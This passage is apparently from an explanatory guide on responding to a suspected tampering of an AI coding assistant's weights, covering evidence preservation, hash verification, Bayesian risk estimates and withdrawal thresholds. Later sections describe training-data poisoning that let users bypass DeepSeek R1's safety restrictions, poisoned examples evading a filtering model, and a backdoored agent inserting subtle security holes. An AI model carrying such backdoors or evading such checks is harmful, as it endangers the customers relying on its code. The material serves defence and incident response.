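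Records on other machines also need protection. Many systems delete logs automatically after a few weeks, so the firm should suspend deletion at once. It should also save prompts, answers and model settings. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI incidents can be hard to reproduce, so a saved answer may be the only proof of what the assistant did.

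Collecting evidence delays recovery, and NIST advises organisations to balance the two. Some organisations let an intruder continue in an isolated environment to learn more, but the intruder may use the time to break into other systems. The firm has little reason to take that risk, since it can study its copies of the weights. It should revoke every credential that the server held and search its other machines for signs of the same intruder, starting with any that could write to the backups or use the signing key.

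### Finding a record the intruder could not change

Next, the firm needs a hash of the assistant that someone recorded before the break-in and stored out of the intruder's reach. A signed entry in a public log would be best. Otherwise, the firm might find a hash in a report it sent to an auditor, or compute one from an offline backup.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and other agencies issued guidelines for secure AI development in 2023. The agencies advise developers to keep offline backups of critical resources and to share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets, according to a summary by LRQA, an assurance company.

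Ordinary backups may not go back far enough. If the firm copies the server every night and keeps each copy for 30 days, and an intruder altered the weights 40 days ago, every surviving backup will contain the altered weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in storage that allows each file to be written only once, which would protect model backups equally well.

Someone should retrieve the reference hash using an account, computer and network that the intruder has not touched. The hash must also have been recorded before the earliest possible break-in.

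### From hashes to new tests

The firm can now use a clean machine to hash every component of the deployment stack and compare the results with the signed manifest. It should check the production machines as well as the breached server. This check is quick, and doing it before any behavioural test establishes exactly what the test will measure.

Each mismatch needs an explanation. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to approve each deployment, and keeping a log of who approved it, what tests were run and how the model should behave. The firm could then quickly check the log to see whether a changed prompt was an approved update.

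The firm should then rebuild the harness on clean machines, check the question file against its earlier hash, and test the new harness on some deliberately altered models. If the assistant's original answers are still stored somewhere safe, rescoring them will show whether the 90% in the old report was accurate.

If someone has legitimately converted or fine-tuned the file, the firm has to compare the weights themselves with a reference copy. It should do this before the behavioural tests because the differences can guide them. For example, if only seven neurons have changed, testers can search for inputs that activate them.

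The behavioural tests come last. They should use new questions and the exact form of the assistant that customers will get.

### How much each check changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much the firm should learn from each result. If the assistant passes a check, the chance that someone altered it is

P(altered | pass) = P(pass | altered) × P(altered) / [P(pass | altered) × P(altered) + P(pass | unaltered) × P(unaltered)].

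Suppose there is a 10% chance that the intruder altered the weights after release. An altered model passes the accuracy test 95% of the time, because most attackers would preserve its ordinary abilities, and an unaltered one passes 99% of the time. After a pass, the chance of alteration is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 9.6%.

In a hash check, an unaltered file always matches the reference hash, while an altered file matches only if the intruder also replaced that hash. The chance of this is 5% if the firm stored the hash separately. Every row of the table starts from 10%, and all the probabilities in the second and third columns are assumptions.

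| Result | Probability if altered | Probability if unaltered | Chance of alteration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test passed | 95% | 99% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy test failed | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| Hash matches a reference from the breached server | 90% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Hash matches a separately stored reference | 5% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Hash matches two references from the same separate store | 5% | 100% | 0.6% |
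| Hash matches two references from independent stores | 0.25% | 100% | 0.03% |

A second hash helps only if it comes from an independent store, because an intruder who could replace one hash in a store could replace both. If the independent store has its own 5% chance of replacement, the second hash cuts the remaining risk by a factor of 20.

If the assistant passes both the accuracy test and a separate hash check, and the results are independent, the chance that it was altered is about 0.5%, regardless of the order of the checks. But the hash check takes about a minute and provides nearly all of the reduction in that probability, so the firm should run it before spending hours on the accuracy test. The results are independent only if the intruder doesn't control the harness, so the firm rebuilds it before testing.

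The result depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance that the intruder had replaced the reference. If that chance were 20%, a match would leave a 2.2% chance that the model had been altered. Investigating who could write to the reference store may therefore be a better use of time than running another round of tests.

These figures exclude poisoning before release. If the firm puts that risk at 1%, a matching hash does not change it, and poisoning becomes a bigger concern than the intruder.

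### When to withdraw or restore the assistant

The firm has to decide whether to keep the assistant running during the investigation. Suppose an altered assistant would do $2 million of damage a day and each day offline costs $50,000. Taking the assistant offline is then worthwhile if the chance that it has been altered is above 50,000 / 2,000,000, or 2.5%.

At 10%, the firm should withdraw the assistant immediately. Passing the accuracy test would not justify restoring it, since 9.6% is still well above the threshold. A match with a separately stored hash would justify restoring it, even if the behavioural tests had not finished. The firm would have to use clean machines with a verified deployment stack, because the match does not make the breached server safe. NIST's draft advises defining in advance what should trigger a rollback of an AI component, and a firm could set such a threshold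 before any breach.

The threshold for withdrawing the assistant depends on what it can do. If it runs commands on customers' machines, even a small chance of alteration may justify withdrawal. If it only suggests code for a person to review, the firm might keep a restricted version running. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in sandboxes, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Banerjee and Aarne describe similar measures as *AI control*, which aims to detect and block harmful behaviour by a model that may be compromised. These restrictions would make it harder for the assistant to steal credentials, but they would not stop it from writing a subtle security hole that a reviewer misses.

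The firm could also switch temporarily to another developer's model. Whatever it decides, it should record the reasons. According to Inc. Russia, the October practices recommend documenting each decision to resume and the remaining risk the organisation accepted.

### Altered, poisoned or undecidable

The firm can conclude that someone altered the assistant after release if the file differs from a trustworthy reference and no approved change explains the difference. A mismatch alone is strong evidence but not proof, because poor record-keeping can also cause one. If 2% of unaltered files fail to match for this reason, a mismatch raises the chance of alteration from 10% to 84%.

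The firm responds by restoring the verified copy. Copying 14 GB takes little time, but rebuilding the machines that run the model may take days. If the firm has a reliable reference only for an older version, it also loses later improvements and may bring back known flaws.

Reviewing what the altered assistant wrote could take far more work. At a million requests a day, 20 days of exposure would leave 20 million answers to check. The firm should keep the altered file, because comparing it with the original may reveal a trigger or a type of malicious code to search for. Banerjee and Aarne imagine developers discovering after nine months that a widely used coding agent was compromised. Companies then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe.

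If the file matches its reference but tests or outside reports reveal a backdoor, the firm should suspect that the model was poisoned before release. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Restoring the verified copy would not remove this kind of backdoor, so the firm needs a version from before the poisoning or a new training run.

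The computing cost of retraining depends on which training stage used the poisoned data. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. For a model with 7 billion weights and an assumed 2 trillion training tokens, a GPU performing 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 58,000 hours, or about $146,000 at $2.50 an hour. If only a fine-tuning dataset of 100 million tokens was poisoned, repeating that stage would take the same GPU about three hours.

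Before retraining, the firm has to find and remove the poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter catching 99.9% of it would be inadequate. An attacker who needs 287,000 poisoned tokens to get past the filter could plant 287 million, which is only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token dataset. Searching is easier if the firm knows what the backdoor does, but Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer whose poisoned examples got past a language model that had been given an exact description of the attack.

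Good records reduce the amount of retraining. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to the training data and keeping signed copies of the model from different stages of training. If the logs show when the bad data entered, the firm can restart training from the last copy saved before that point. Saving the weights after each of 500,000 training steps would take an impractical 7 million gigabytes, but 100 copies would take only 1,400 gigabytes.

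If no trustworthy reference survives, the firm may be unable to tell whether the intruder altered the assistant. Passing the accuracy test would leave the risk at 9.6%, and even a clean scan of the weights would not rule out a backdoor. In that case, the firm should tell its customers that it does not know whether the assistant was altered.

Because the risk is still above the 2.5% threshold, the firm should replace the assistant. If it built the assistant from a public base model, it can download a signed copy of that model and repeat the fine-tuning with data it has checked, which costs much less than training from scratch. Otherwise, it can buy a replacement or keep the old assistant only for low-risk work under tight restrictions. If it keeps the old model, it should store the file's hash somewhere safe to detect later changes.
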